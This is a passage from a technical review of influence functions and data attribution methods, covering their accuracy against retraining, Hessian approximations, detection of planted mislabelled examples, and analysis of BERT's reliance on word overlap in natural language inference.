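(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

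The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For the usual losses, this amounts to training on the network's own predictions instead of the true labels, so θˢ already minimises this term. The second term pushes the network to do worse on z, and the third is the damping. In the one-parameter example without damping, the PBRF gives a change of −7/39, or about −0.179, close to the influence estimate of −0.175.

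To test this, Bae and colleagues deleted random training examples one at a time and compared the influence scores with three measures of the effect. These are the Spearman correlations on MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
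| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The figures are rough because each network had only 20 deletions, but every figure in the first column is close to zero. The deletions were random, whereas Basu and colleagues chose the most influential images. Most random deletions probably have tiny effects that are hard to rank, which may be why LeNet's results were worse here than in the earlier test.

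Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks are not fragile but estimate something different from what people had assumed. The functions estimate how this model would change if it were pushed away from one example while its other predictions stayed much the same. That can be enough to find influential or mislabelled examples. But someone who plans to delete data and train a new model needs to know the effect of retraining (the first column), and a high correlation with the PBRF doesn't measure that effect.

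The PBRF has since become a common way to justify the method. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to interpret scores for large language models, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers should distinguish the quantity they want to estimate from the approximation they use.

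### Does a better Hessian help?

The solver error was small in these experiments partly because the networks were small enough for LiSSA. For larger models, researchers often use K-FAC, which handles each layer separately and assumes that the inputs to a layer are independent of the gradients coming back to it. It therefore estimates the curvature in a given direction as a product of two averages.

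That product of averages can be badly wrong. Suppose the squared input is 2 and the squared gradient is 0 in half the examples, and the reverse in the other half. Both averages are 1, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 1. The true value is 0, because the squared input times the squared gradient is 0 in every example. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of them from the data, which corrects this kind of error.

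Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Hessians Matter* that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, even though many other assumptions behind the scores fail. They used small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the networks' depth, width and length of training. Most of the loss in quality came from errors in K-FAC's curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects. This supports using EK-FAC over K-FAC, though networks this small can't show how much the remaining errors matter in a language model.

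### Removing many examples at once

Many practical questions concern groups, such as all the records from one hospital or all the labels from one worker. The simplest estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' scores. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this estimate on logistic regression with five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and MNIST. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the test hard, they chose many groups whose members were similar to each other or had a strong combined influence.

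The summed scores ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but often underestimated the size of the effect. The exceptions were groups that opposed the output, where the scores could overestimate the fall in loss.

As with single examples, the underestimates occur because the formula doesn't account for the curvature lost when the data is removed. A single Newton step, which corrects for this, was accurate on most of the datasets.

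The predicted order is correct if the groups supply similar shares of the curvature, but it can be wrong otherwise. Suppose one group has a predicted movement of 3 and supplies a tenth of the curvature in its direction, while another has a predicted movement of 2 and supplies six-tenths. With a quadratic loss, the true movement is the prediction divided by the share of the curvature that remains, which gives about 3.3 for the first group and 5 for the second, so the predicted order is wrong. Koh and colleagues proved that the ranking is good in some special cases, such as removing several copies of one example, and constructed counterexamples for more general ones. Why the rankings were so good on real datasets remained an open question.

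They also applied the method to naturally occurring groups. In a dataset for recognising whether one sentence follows from another, a crowdworker's influence was unrelated to how many examples they had written. In a dataset of chemicals and diseases labelled by automatic rules, a rule's influence depended on how many examples it labelled, not on its accuracy.

All these models had convex losses. Bae and colleagues tested a neural network on MNIST and found that linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the data. The warm-start gap also grew.

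### Retraining is a noisy yardstick

Even a perfect estimate of an example's average effect would not always match leave-one-out retraining, because training runs also differ by chance, a problem Mlodozeniec and colleagues study. These differences can be much larger than the effect of one example. Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing an example raises the average loss by 0.001. It would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the effect. Removing a larger group of examples makes the effect easier to detect, which is why Basu and colleagues suggested testing groups on ImageNet.

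The scores depend on the training run. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions and two other attribution methods, TracIn and TRAK, gave inconsistent scores when the order of the training data changed. A list of influential examples for one model may therefore not apply to another model trained on the same data.

A test can avoid this problem by averaging over many runs, or by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data so that only the deletion differs between runs. The second approach shows what one specific model would have done without the deleted data, and it suits methods that follow the training run.

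### Following the training run

Unrolled differentiation tracks how a small change in an example's weight affects each training step. Let d be the gap between the parameters of a run without example z and those of the original run. If training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η and batches of B examples, the gap after one more step is approximately

d_new = (I − ηH_t) d + (η/B) ∇L(z, θ_t),

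where H_t is the Hessian of the current batch, and the last term appears only if z is in that batch. Curvature shrinks the existing gap, and each appearance of z adds to it. In a direction where every step shrinks the gap by a tenth, only about 12% of it is left after 20 steps. In a flat direction it can last until the end of training.

This also leads to the ordinary influence formula. An example appears in a fraction B/n of the batches, so the last term adds (η/n)∇L(z, θ) per step on average. If training continues near a minimum until shrinkage and addition balance, then Hd = (1/n)∇L(z, θ), so the gap d is (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), the movement that an influence function predicts. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this link for long training runs, without assuming that the loss is convex. Unrolling tends to be more accurate than influence functions in experiments, but it takes much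 more computation, which led to approximations such as SOURCE (Juhan Bae and colleagues, 2024).

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined the errors in methods of this kind. One large source of error was that the formulas assumed plain gradient descent, whereas most modern models use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' scores with the results of retraining with an example left out of a single update. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, at their lowest learning rate, the correction raised the Spearman correlation from 0.33 to 0.67.

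The rest of the error came mostly from the straight-line approximation, which gets worse with larger steps and longer runs. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the corrected Llama figure was only 0.28. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the figure fell from 0.79 to 0.09 as the learning rate rose a hundredfold. But in the MNIST networks, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect for examples used near the end of training. These methods are therefore better suited to short fine-tuning runs with small steps than to long ones with large steps.

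In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivative through the training run exactly instead of approximating it. Their method fixes all the randomness, then works backwards from the query's loss through every training step, including the optimiser's running averages. One backward pass scores every training example for that query. They tested the method by removing random subsets of 1% of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones. The average Spearman correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model.

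On the same tests, the existing methods TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions reached a correlation of only about 0.25 for ResNet-9 and did no better than chance for Gemma-2B. Part of the difference arises because MAGIC has access to the exact run it has to predict, while the other methods are better suited to predicting average behaviour over runs. Still, MAGIC's result shows that an influence estimate can predict retraining very well in a deep network, so the low correlations in earlier tests were not inevitable.

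MAGIC is still a straight-line extrapolation, and its accuracy falls when the experimenters remove 20% of the data. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which is practical for one query but not for thousands. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those early steps.

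## Finding faults that experimenters planted

An influence score that poorly predicts the results of retraining may still be good enough to identify the training examples that damaged a model. Researchers rarely know which examples in a real dataset are harmful, so to test this they corrupt part of a dataset themselves, train a model on it and count how many of the corrupted examples they can find using the scores.

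### A hospital dataset with children removed

Koh and Liang planted a selection bias in the records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals. They used logistic regression on 127 features per patient to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included only 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had. After this change, the model misclassified many of the children in the test set.

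A common way to debug such a model is to look for unusually large coefficients. This failed because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then chose a misclassified child at random as the query. The four training children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The three who had returned pushed the model away from the correct answer, and the fourth pushed it towards that answer. Koh and Liang also calculated how changes to each feature in these four records would affect the query's loss, and found that the child feature accounted for much of the records' influence.

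The formula predicts scores this large when little other data constrains a parameter, as with the rare word in the spam filter described earlier. Only four patients in 20,000 had the child feature, so each had a large effect on its coefficient.

The three opposing records are correct, however, and deleting them would leave the model with one child to learn from. The dataset needs the 20 missing children, who have no scores. Someone has to look at the four records and realise that they are a poor sample. The test also started from a child whom the model had misclassified, so Koh and Liang already knew about an error. A table of readmissions by age group would probably have revealed the problem too, but they did not try one.

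### Self-influence and wrong labels

A search for wrong labels often has to start without a misclassified query. Koh and Liang therefore used each training example as its own query. The result is the example's self-influence,

(1/n) ∇L(z, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*),

which estimates how much the model's loss on z would rise if z had been missing from the training data. If H is positive definite, this is never negative, because every example supports its own recorded label. A correctly labelled email usually resembles many others with the same label, so the model would classify it correctly anyway. A mislabelled email gets little help from the rest of the data, so its own presence matters more.

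In logistic regression, self-influence without the factor 1/n is (1 − p)² xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The first factor depends only on the loss, and the second is large for examples with unusual features. Suppose one email has p = 0.1 and xᵀH⁻¹x = 5, and another has p = 0.5 and xᵀH⁻¹x = 40. The second email has the higher self-influence, 10 against about 4, even though its loss is lower. It could be a mislabelled email full of rare words. The model can partly fit the wrong label by adjusting parameters that few other emails use. This lowers the email's loss, so ranking emails by loss can miss the error.

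Koh and Liang tested the idea with a logistic regression spam classifier trained on the words in 4,147 emails. They flipped a random 10% of the labels ("spam" or "not spam"), then simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped label. They repeated this 40 times with different flips. For the same number of checks, checking in this order found more of the flipped labels and gave better accuracy on test emails than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random. The comparison with loss matters most because ranking by loss takes far less computation.

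Wrong labels are harder to find with neural networks because the networks can memorise them. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which needs no Hessian. It multiplies the gradients of the query and the training example at several saved points in the training run, weights each product by the learning rate and adds them up. To test it, they took 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and gave each one the wrong label that a well-trained network scored highest. A network trained on the altered data reached 99.6% accuracy on it, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels.

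When the researchers ranked the images by self-influence, the first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with under 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. One likely reason for the gap is that a memorised image has a small gradient by the end of training, and TracIn also uses gradients from before the network memorised it.

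The gap is sometimes narrower. On MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, *f-INE* found TracIn less than 4% better than influence functions on average. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reported similar results for all the attribution methods it compared, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels flipped.

### When the errors fall on one class

Labelling bias, unlike random flips, concentrates errors in particular groups, so fairness constraints that rely on the recorded labels can fail. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in each group would repay it. The records are right for group A but list ten of the people in group B who would repay as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records exactly appears to make no errors in either group, so it passes a test of equal error rates while refusing ten people who would have repaid.

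Requiring equal approval rates would force ten more approvals in group B or ten fewer in group A. But this requirement sets only the number of approvals, and the wrong labels still count against the ten people who deserve one. Jørgensen and colleagues cite theoretical work on this point by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, which covers demographic parity, equalised odds (equal error rates) and calibration.

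Jørgensen and colleagues tried to find the wrong labels instead. They took the 11,791 training images of 4s and 9s in MNIST, relabelled a fifth of the 9s as 4s, and trained a small convolutional network. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network misclassified. Unlike self-influence, this method requires test images with trustworthy labels. To make the Hessian easy to invert, they kept only its diagonal, which ignores interactions between parameters but means they only had to divide by each entry.

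Most of the images with flipped labels pushed the model strongly away from the correct answers. A single threshold on this effect flagged almost 90% of them and only 0.40% of the other images. That is about 1,070 wrong labels and 40 false alarms, so a person checking the flagged images would find errors in nearly all of them.

The same approach worked much less well on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The researchers trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, after changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. Their ResNet-18 was a much larger network, so they computed the Hessian for its last layer only, treating the earlier layers as fixed. Scans with changed labels still tended to have more harmful scores, but many correctly labelled scans also had harmful scores.

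For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most strongly opposing scans had flipped labels. This is weak evidence, although the researchers consider it better than chance. If about half the labels were positive, a tenth of the training labels were flipped, and ten scans chosen at random would include at least three flipped ones about 7% of the time. Some of the other opposing scans contained odd patterns or visual artefacts, which may be worth knowing about even if their labels are right.

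Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the last-layer shortcut made the scores less reliable, and that the network may not have learned the task well from the limited data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the dataset, the network and the Hessian approximation all differed from those in the MNIST test.

In both tests, the errors affected a class rather than a demographic group. Labelling bias against women, for example, might mean that doctors missed the condition more often in women than in men. An auditor would then have to compare how often the scores flagged women and men, and neither test included this comparison.

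Errors concentrated in one class also seem harder to find with self-influence. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) used TracIn to compare four ways of ranking suspicious examples on three image datasets and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was best at finding randomly flipped labels, but did substantially worse when only one class contained errors. There were also fewer errors in total in that case, which by itself makes self-influence less effective. Concentration should still matter, because if hundreds of 9s are labelled "4", the network will learn much the same mistake without any one of them, so each has less influence on itself.

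In a more extreme test, Myrtakis and colleagues added a batch of clothing pictures to CIFAR-10 under the label of an existing class. The network learned to give them that label every time, and none of the four rankings could separate them from ordinary images. For the same reason, self-influence might miss an artefact shared by hundreds of examples.

### Simpler detectors and more realistic errors

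Apart from the spam experiment, these tests provide little evidence about whether a method that needs less computation would find the same errors. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, ran a much broader comparison on 19 datasets of text and tables. They compared self-influence and TracIn with simpler detectors, such as the loss on each example or the confidence of models that had not trained on it. The best detector varied from dataset to dataset, and none was clearly best overall.

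The wrong labels in this benchmark came from automatic rules. One rule, quoted in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025), labels a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". The rule gets "far from pleasant" wrong, but a model can learn the rule along with its mistakes, and then the wrong label has a low loss and looks normal. When George and colleagues repeated the test with randomly flipped labels, the detectors usually did better, but how well a detector did on these didn't predict how well it did on the rule-based errors. Success with planted random errors may therefore be a poor guide to how a method will perform on real ones.

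Newer comparisons give conflicting results on whether simple similarity is enough to find planted faults. In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) use the network's internal features to find the examples in a small reference set that are most similar to a suspect example, then count how many share its label. They report that this beats confidence-based methods and gradient-based ones, including influence functions. But in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), feature similarity did barely better than chance. The results probably differ because the version Li, Zhao and colleagues tested ignored the labels, while the method of Dang and colleagues depends on them.

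Li and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on which output the scores explain. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them with wrong labels, and measured influence on 5,000 images with verified labels. They tried three measures of the network's behaviour on the verified images: the loss, the raw score for the correct class, and the margin by which that score exceeds the highest score for any other class. The table gives the share of wrong labels among the 10% of training images that ranked as most harmful under each measure.

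| Method | Loss | Raw score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | 65% | 49% | 78% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Similarity of final gradients | 51% | 39% | 51% |

Random selection gave 20%. When the researchers removed the images that TracIn ranked highest and retrained, test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points with the raw score and 1.06 with the loss. The best measure differed between methods, and the researchers could identify it only because they knew which labels were wrong. They did not compare these methods with simply ranking the training images by their own loss or confidence.

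Choosing a threshold raises the same difficulty. Jørgensen and colleagues judged theirs by counting flipped labels on either side of it, and Myrtakis and colleagues set theirs from the known number of errors. In George and colleagues' benchmark, removing suspicious examples usually improved the final model if a separate set of clean labels was available for choosing how many to remove. Without clean labels, the selection procedure mostly resulted in no removals. The spam experiment doesn't need a threshold because a person can work down the ranking until they run out of time.

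Removing examples automatically can also harm the groups that an audit is meant to protect. George and colleagues found that detectors tended to remove a larger share of the smaller classes. Chibane and colleagues attribute this partly to models being underconfident about rare classes, which makes correct labels look doubtful. They reduced the problem by calibrating the models, adjusting their confidence to match how often they are right. They did not test influence functions, but self-influence carries a similar risk because it is high for examples with rare features. The four children in the hospital data had correct records but would probably have ranked near the top by self-influence.

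Some evidence comes from errors that nobody planted. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* ranked the original MNIST training images by self-influence, and the researchers judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. These included 3s that looked more like badly formed 8s, and a barely legible 2. The check can't show how many bad labels lay further down the ranking, and the researchers did not compare these images with the 20 that had the highest loss.

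## Word overlap in natural language inference

Real datasets don't come with a list of the training examples behind an artefact. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested whether influence scores could show a model using an artefact that other researchers already suspected in a dataset to make a particular prediction. They also made what they believed was the first comparison between influential training examples and saliency maps for text.

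### A shortcut that usually works

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a standard source of training data, contains about 393,000 pairs from ten genres of English. Each pair has the label "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", but "i live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton" because the speaker might rent a flat.

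A model can often get the right answer just by checking whether the premise and hypothesis share the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,419 training pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of them. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care", and a model could learn a separate rule for those.

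McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models take this shortcut. It has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates, and every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half the pairs. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".

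McCoy and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, on MNLI and tested it. It classified nearly all the entailed pairs correctly and most of the others wrongly, as expected of a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the same pairs. Crowdworkers averaged only 76%, but they were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, so this shortcut probably did not cause their mistakes.

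Han and colleagues pointed out that counting errors in this way reveals a general tendency but can't show how much a model used word overlap on any single pair. They hoped influence scores could measure this for individual pairs.

### Removing a thousand training examples

Han and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base separately for two tasks, with 10,000 training examples each. The first was inference on MNLI, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one label, "non-entailment". The second was sentiment analysis on SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as favourable or not. To save computation, they froze the first eight of BERT-Base's twelve layers and trained only the last four and the output layer. The models reached 84.6% accuracy on inference and 89.6% on sentiment.

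They computed the scores with LiSSA and a damping constant of 0.003, which took about ten minutes per query on one graphics card. Each query used the model's predicted label, whether or not it was correct.

Because influence scores can be inaccurate for deep networks, Han and colleagues first tested them by retraining. For each query, they removed a tenth of the training examples, chosen in one of four ways, and retrained with five random seeds. The table gives the average change in the model's confidence in its original prediction, in percentage points.

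| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposing | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Scores closest to zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The margins of error ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 points, so the drop after removing supporting examples is clear in both tasks. The evidence about opposing examples is weaker, since the rise of 2.01 points on inference has a margin of error of 1.44.

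Random removal is a weak baseline. The three original MNLI labels are about equally common, so roughly 3,300 of the 10,000 pairs were entailments. If the 1,000 strongest supporters of an "entailment" prediction all had that label, removing them would eliminate almost a third of the entailments, which could lower the model's confidence whatever the pairs contained. Removing 1,000 random pairs with the predicted label would have been a better control.

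Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, ran a similar test but also compared influence functions with choosing the training examples closest to the query in the model's internal representation. They used 50 queries per task and, to save time, computed influence using only the last layer of BERT. On MNLI, removing the 500 examples with the highest influence lowered the predicted probability by 41 points, while removing 500 neighbours lowered it by 27 to 31 points, depending on how they measured closeness. On sentiment, the best neighbour method did slightly better than influence functions. When they removed only 50 examples on MNLI, influence functions and random removal both lowered the probability by about 4 points, while the neighbour methods lowered it by 9 to 11. Removal tests like these therefore support using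 influence scores to find large groups of important examples, but give little support for drawing conclusions from the few highest-scoring ones.

### Where saliency maps and influence disagree

Han and colleagues compared the scores with a gradient-based saliency map, which scores each word by multiplying its embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the model) by the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, then reversing the sign. Words with positive scores support the prediction, and those with negative scores count against it. Scores for words can't be compared directly with scores for training examples, so they devised two indirect tests of consistency.

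In the first test, they found the words in each query with the most positive, most negative and median saliency. For each word, they averaged the influence scores of the training examples that contained it and had the predicted label. If saliency and influence agree, the examples containing the word with the most positive saliency should have the highest average influence. This was generally true for sentiment, but the results for inference were roughly the opposite.

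The second test deleted one of these words from the query and recomputed all the influence scores. The table shows how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed in the top ten, on average.

| Word deleted from the query | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive saliency | 65% | 46% |
| Median saliency | 84% | 79% |
| Most negative saliency | 76% | 33% |

Han and colleagues expected deleting the most positive word to cause the biggest change, because that should weaken or even reverse the prediction. This happened with sentiment, but with inference, deleting the most negative word changed the list more.

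In both tasks, however, deleting a word with strong saliency of either sign changed the list much more than deleting a word with median saliency. For inference, the two methods seem to identify the same words as important but differ on their direction.

Han and colleagues argue that inference depends on how words in the two sentences relate, so scoring each word separately has little meaning. In film reviews, by contrast, a single word such as "dull" can decide the answer. The results fit this explanation, but they can't show that the influential examples explain inference any better, because neither test has a known right answer to compare against.

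### The manager and the secretary

Han and colleagues give an example from HANS that their model correctly classified as entailment. The premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". The saliency map marks individual words as counting for or against that answer, but this doesn't show whether the model understood the passive.

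None of the most influential training examples is about managers, secretaries or encouragement. The strongest supporter is "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. Another pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", and a third pairs "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". All three are labelled "entailment". One opposing example, labelled "non-entailment", has a premise about a coalition whose initiatives raise public awareness of personal finance. Its hypothesis rearranges the same words into the statement that personal finance is an initiative.

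As in the query, the two sentences in each of these pairs share many words. Some pairs also reverse the order of phrases, as the query does. Han and colleagues conclude that the model might be relying on word overlap instead of having learned how the active and passive voices are related.

Other BERT models provide stronger evidence for this conclusion. The HANS templates include the mirror image of this pair, in which "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". A model that had learned how the passive works should get both kinds right. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI. Each model classified at least 99% of the entailed passives correctly, but at most 4% of the non-entailed ones. Han and colleagues' model was probably similar, although they froze more layers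 and used less training data. If so, its correct answer about the manager came from a rule that happened to work.

### Measuring the pattern with a curve

A few striking examples could be a coincidence, so Han and colleagues devised a measure that uses all 10,000 training examples. For each query, they rescaled the influence scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then plotted each training pair's score s against its overlap rate, which is 100% when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and fitted the curve

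overlap ≈ a s² + b s + c.

If the pairs with the most influence in either direction have high overlap, the curve bends upward at both ends and a is positive. If overlap is irrelevant to influence, a should be near zero. Han and colleagues count both ends because a strongly opposing example affects the prediction as much as a strongly supporting one. The same method works for any feature that someone can name in advance, such as a negation. (Later methods remove the need to name it.)

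They used 30 HANS pairs as queries, one per template, along with 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. They also negated the hypothesis in each HANS pair labelled "entailment", so that "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor" and the right answer became "non-entailment". The table gives the average value of a in thousandths.

| Queries | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicted entailment | +3.28 | not reported |
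| HANS, model predicted non-entailment | +3.30 | not reported |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | +0.65 | not reported |
| Entailed HANS pairs, original | +3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with the hypothesis negated | +0.53 | +0.27 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model still detects word overlap when it predicts "non-entailment", because a is almost the same for both predictions. They also conclude that the model relies on overlap less for ordinary sentences than for HANS pairs, and that in queries with high overlap, a negation, which is also an artefact, weakens the effect of overlap.

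With a = 0.00328, the squared term raises the predicted overlap by only about one percentage point for a pair two standard deviations from the mean, but by 33 points for a pair ten standard deviations away. The bend therefore matters only for pairs with extreme scores, which also have by far the most effect on the fitted curve.

### What else could bend the curve

Han and colleagues warn that the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model exploited an artefact. Several other causes could produce the same numbers.

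The match between +3.28 and +3.30 is less informative than it looks. With only two possible labels, anything that makes the model more confident in "entailment" makes it less confident in "non-entailment". Swapping a query's label therefore changes only the sign of each rescaled influence score. Squaring removes the sign, so a stays the same. This means a doesn't show whether the model answered "entailment" because of the shared words or "non-entailment" in spite of them. The coefficient b does change sign, but Han and colleagues didn't report it.

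Outliers are another possible cause. Barshan and colleagues found with handwritten digits that a few high-loss examples can top the rankings for many unrelated queries. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the same with BERT on sentiment and inference. *FastIF* compared influence scores across 400 queries that a BERT model trained on MNLI had misclassified. Training examples' average influence on one of the three groups of HANS pairs correlated at 0.99 with their influence on another group, and at 0.67 to 0.92 with their influence on MNLI queries. These figures cover only training examples that had scores in both groups, but they suggest that a score can depend more on the training example than on the query.

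If the same few high-loss pairs dominate every ranking, and the two sentences in each happen to share many words, then *a* will be positive for nearly every query, including those for which the model ignored overlap. One of the opposing examples for the manager query may be such a pair. It consists of "H'm, yes, that might be, said John" and "Yes, that might be the case, said John", and is labelled "non-entailment", which many readers would consider a mistake.

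Such pairs could still be evidence of the shortcut. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will have a high loss on overlapping pairs with the opposite label, which gives those pairs more influence. But this would be evidence about the model in general, which HANS already provides, and Han and colleagues wanted a measure for individual predictions.

Outliers alone can't explain why *a* is five times as large for HANS pairs as for ordinary ones, so the query must matter too. However, the two kinds of query differ in length as well as overlap. According to *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021), MNLI sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens (words or parts of words), of which the premise and hypothesis share only one or two, while HANS sentences are shorter and share nearly all of theirs. If short training pairs are the main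 influence on short queries, and tend to repeat more words, sentence length could produce some of the difference. Another, simpler possibility is that a model can't rely on shared words when a query has few of them.

The negation experiment has a similar flaw, because negating the hypothesis also reduces the overlap. All five words of "The lawyers saw the professor" appear in the premise, but only four of the seven words in "The lawyers did not see the professor" do. The lower overlap, rather than competition between artefacts, might explain some of the fall from 3.05 to 0.53. Adding a few neutral words to the hypothesis instead of a negation would help separate the two effects.

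Influence may also reflect information that a model represents but does not use. In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) use a variant of influence based on the angle between two examples' gradients. They show that when both examples have the same label and the gradients cover only the output-layer parameters for that label, this variant equals the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations of the examples. If a BERT model's representations encode word overlap, the variant would then link queries that have high overlap with training pairs that also do, even if the output layer ignored overlap.

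### Is the pattern even necessary?

A flat curve would rule the artefact out only if the pattern is necessary, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Under the influence formula, examples that the model fits well have little influence. Suppose a model has learned the shortcut so well that it gives the right label a probability of 0.99 for a typical overlapping entailment, but only 0.6 for a typical pair with few shared words. In logistic regression, the overlapping pair would then have a fortieth of the other pair's influence, all else being equal. Each pair also has less influence when many others support the same rule, as with the mislabelled 9s. Heavy reliance on overlap could therefore flatten the curve, or even bend it downward.

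Pezeshkpour and colleagues found similar results. Among 1,000 HANS pairs, they examined those that their BERT model had wrongly labelled "entailment", the error expected from the shortcut. The ten most influential training pairs had an average overlap rate of 0.44, barely above the 0.40 of randomly chosen pairs. The rate rose to 0.56 with relative influence, the correction that Barshan and colleagues proposed, and was 0.57 with a nearest-neighbour search.

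Whether the model appears to use word overlap therefore depends on which ranking an investigator chooses. The results may differ from Han and colleagues' because Pezeshkpour and colleagues scored only the last layer, looked at the top ten pairs instead of a curve, and had a less accurate model (71.2% on MNLI). Even so, a weak pattern in plain influence scores is poor evidence that a model is free of an artefact.

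Given the result for nearest neighbours, influence functions may not be needed here. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) reports an artefact found with neighbours alone. A BERT model trained on 1,666 inference pairs wrongly predicted "contradiction" for a premise about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt. The nearest training pairs were all contradictions that mentioned colours. A saliency map confirmed that the model was using the colour words, and the error disappeared after training on additional pairs that people had edited slightly to change the right answer. On small datasets, the nearest-neighbour method was about 300 times as fast as influence functions.

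### How much thirty pairs can show

Han and colleagues give no standard errors for their averages of a, and the 30 HANS queries divide into two groups according to the model's prediction, so the figures +3.28 and +3.30 could easily be this close by chance. Each template also has only one pair, so we can't tell whether a difference comes from the template's grammar or from the particular words.

The training sample also limits the measure. Only 2,419 of MNLI's 393,000 pairs have complete overlap, so a random sample of 10,000 pairs would contain about 55 of these that support the shortcut and seven that contradict it. Many other pairs have partial overlap, but a few unusual pairs could determine the curve's shape at its ends.

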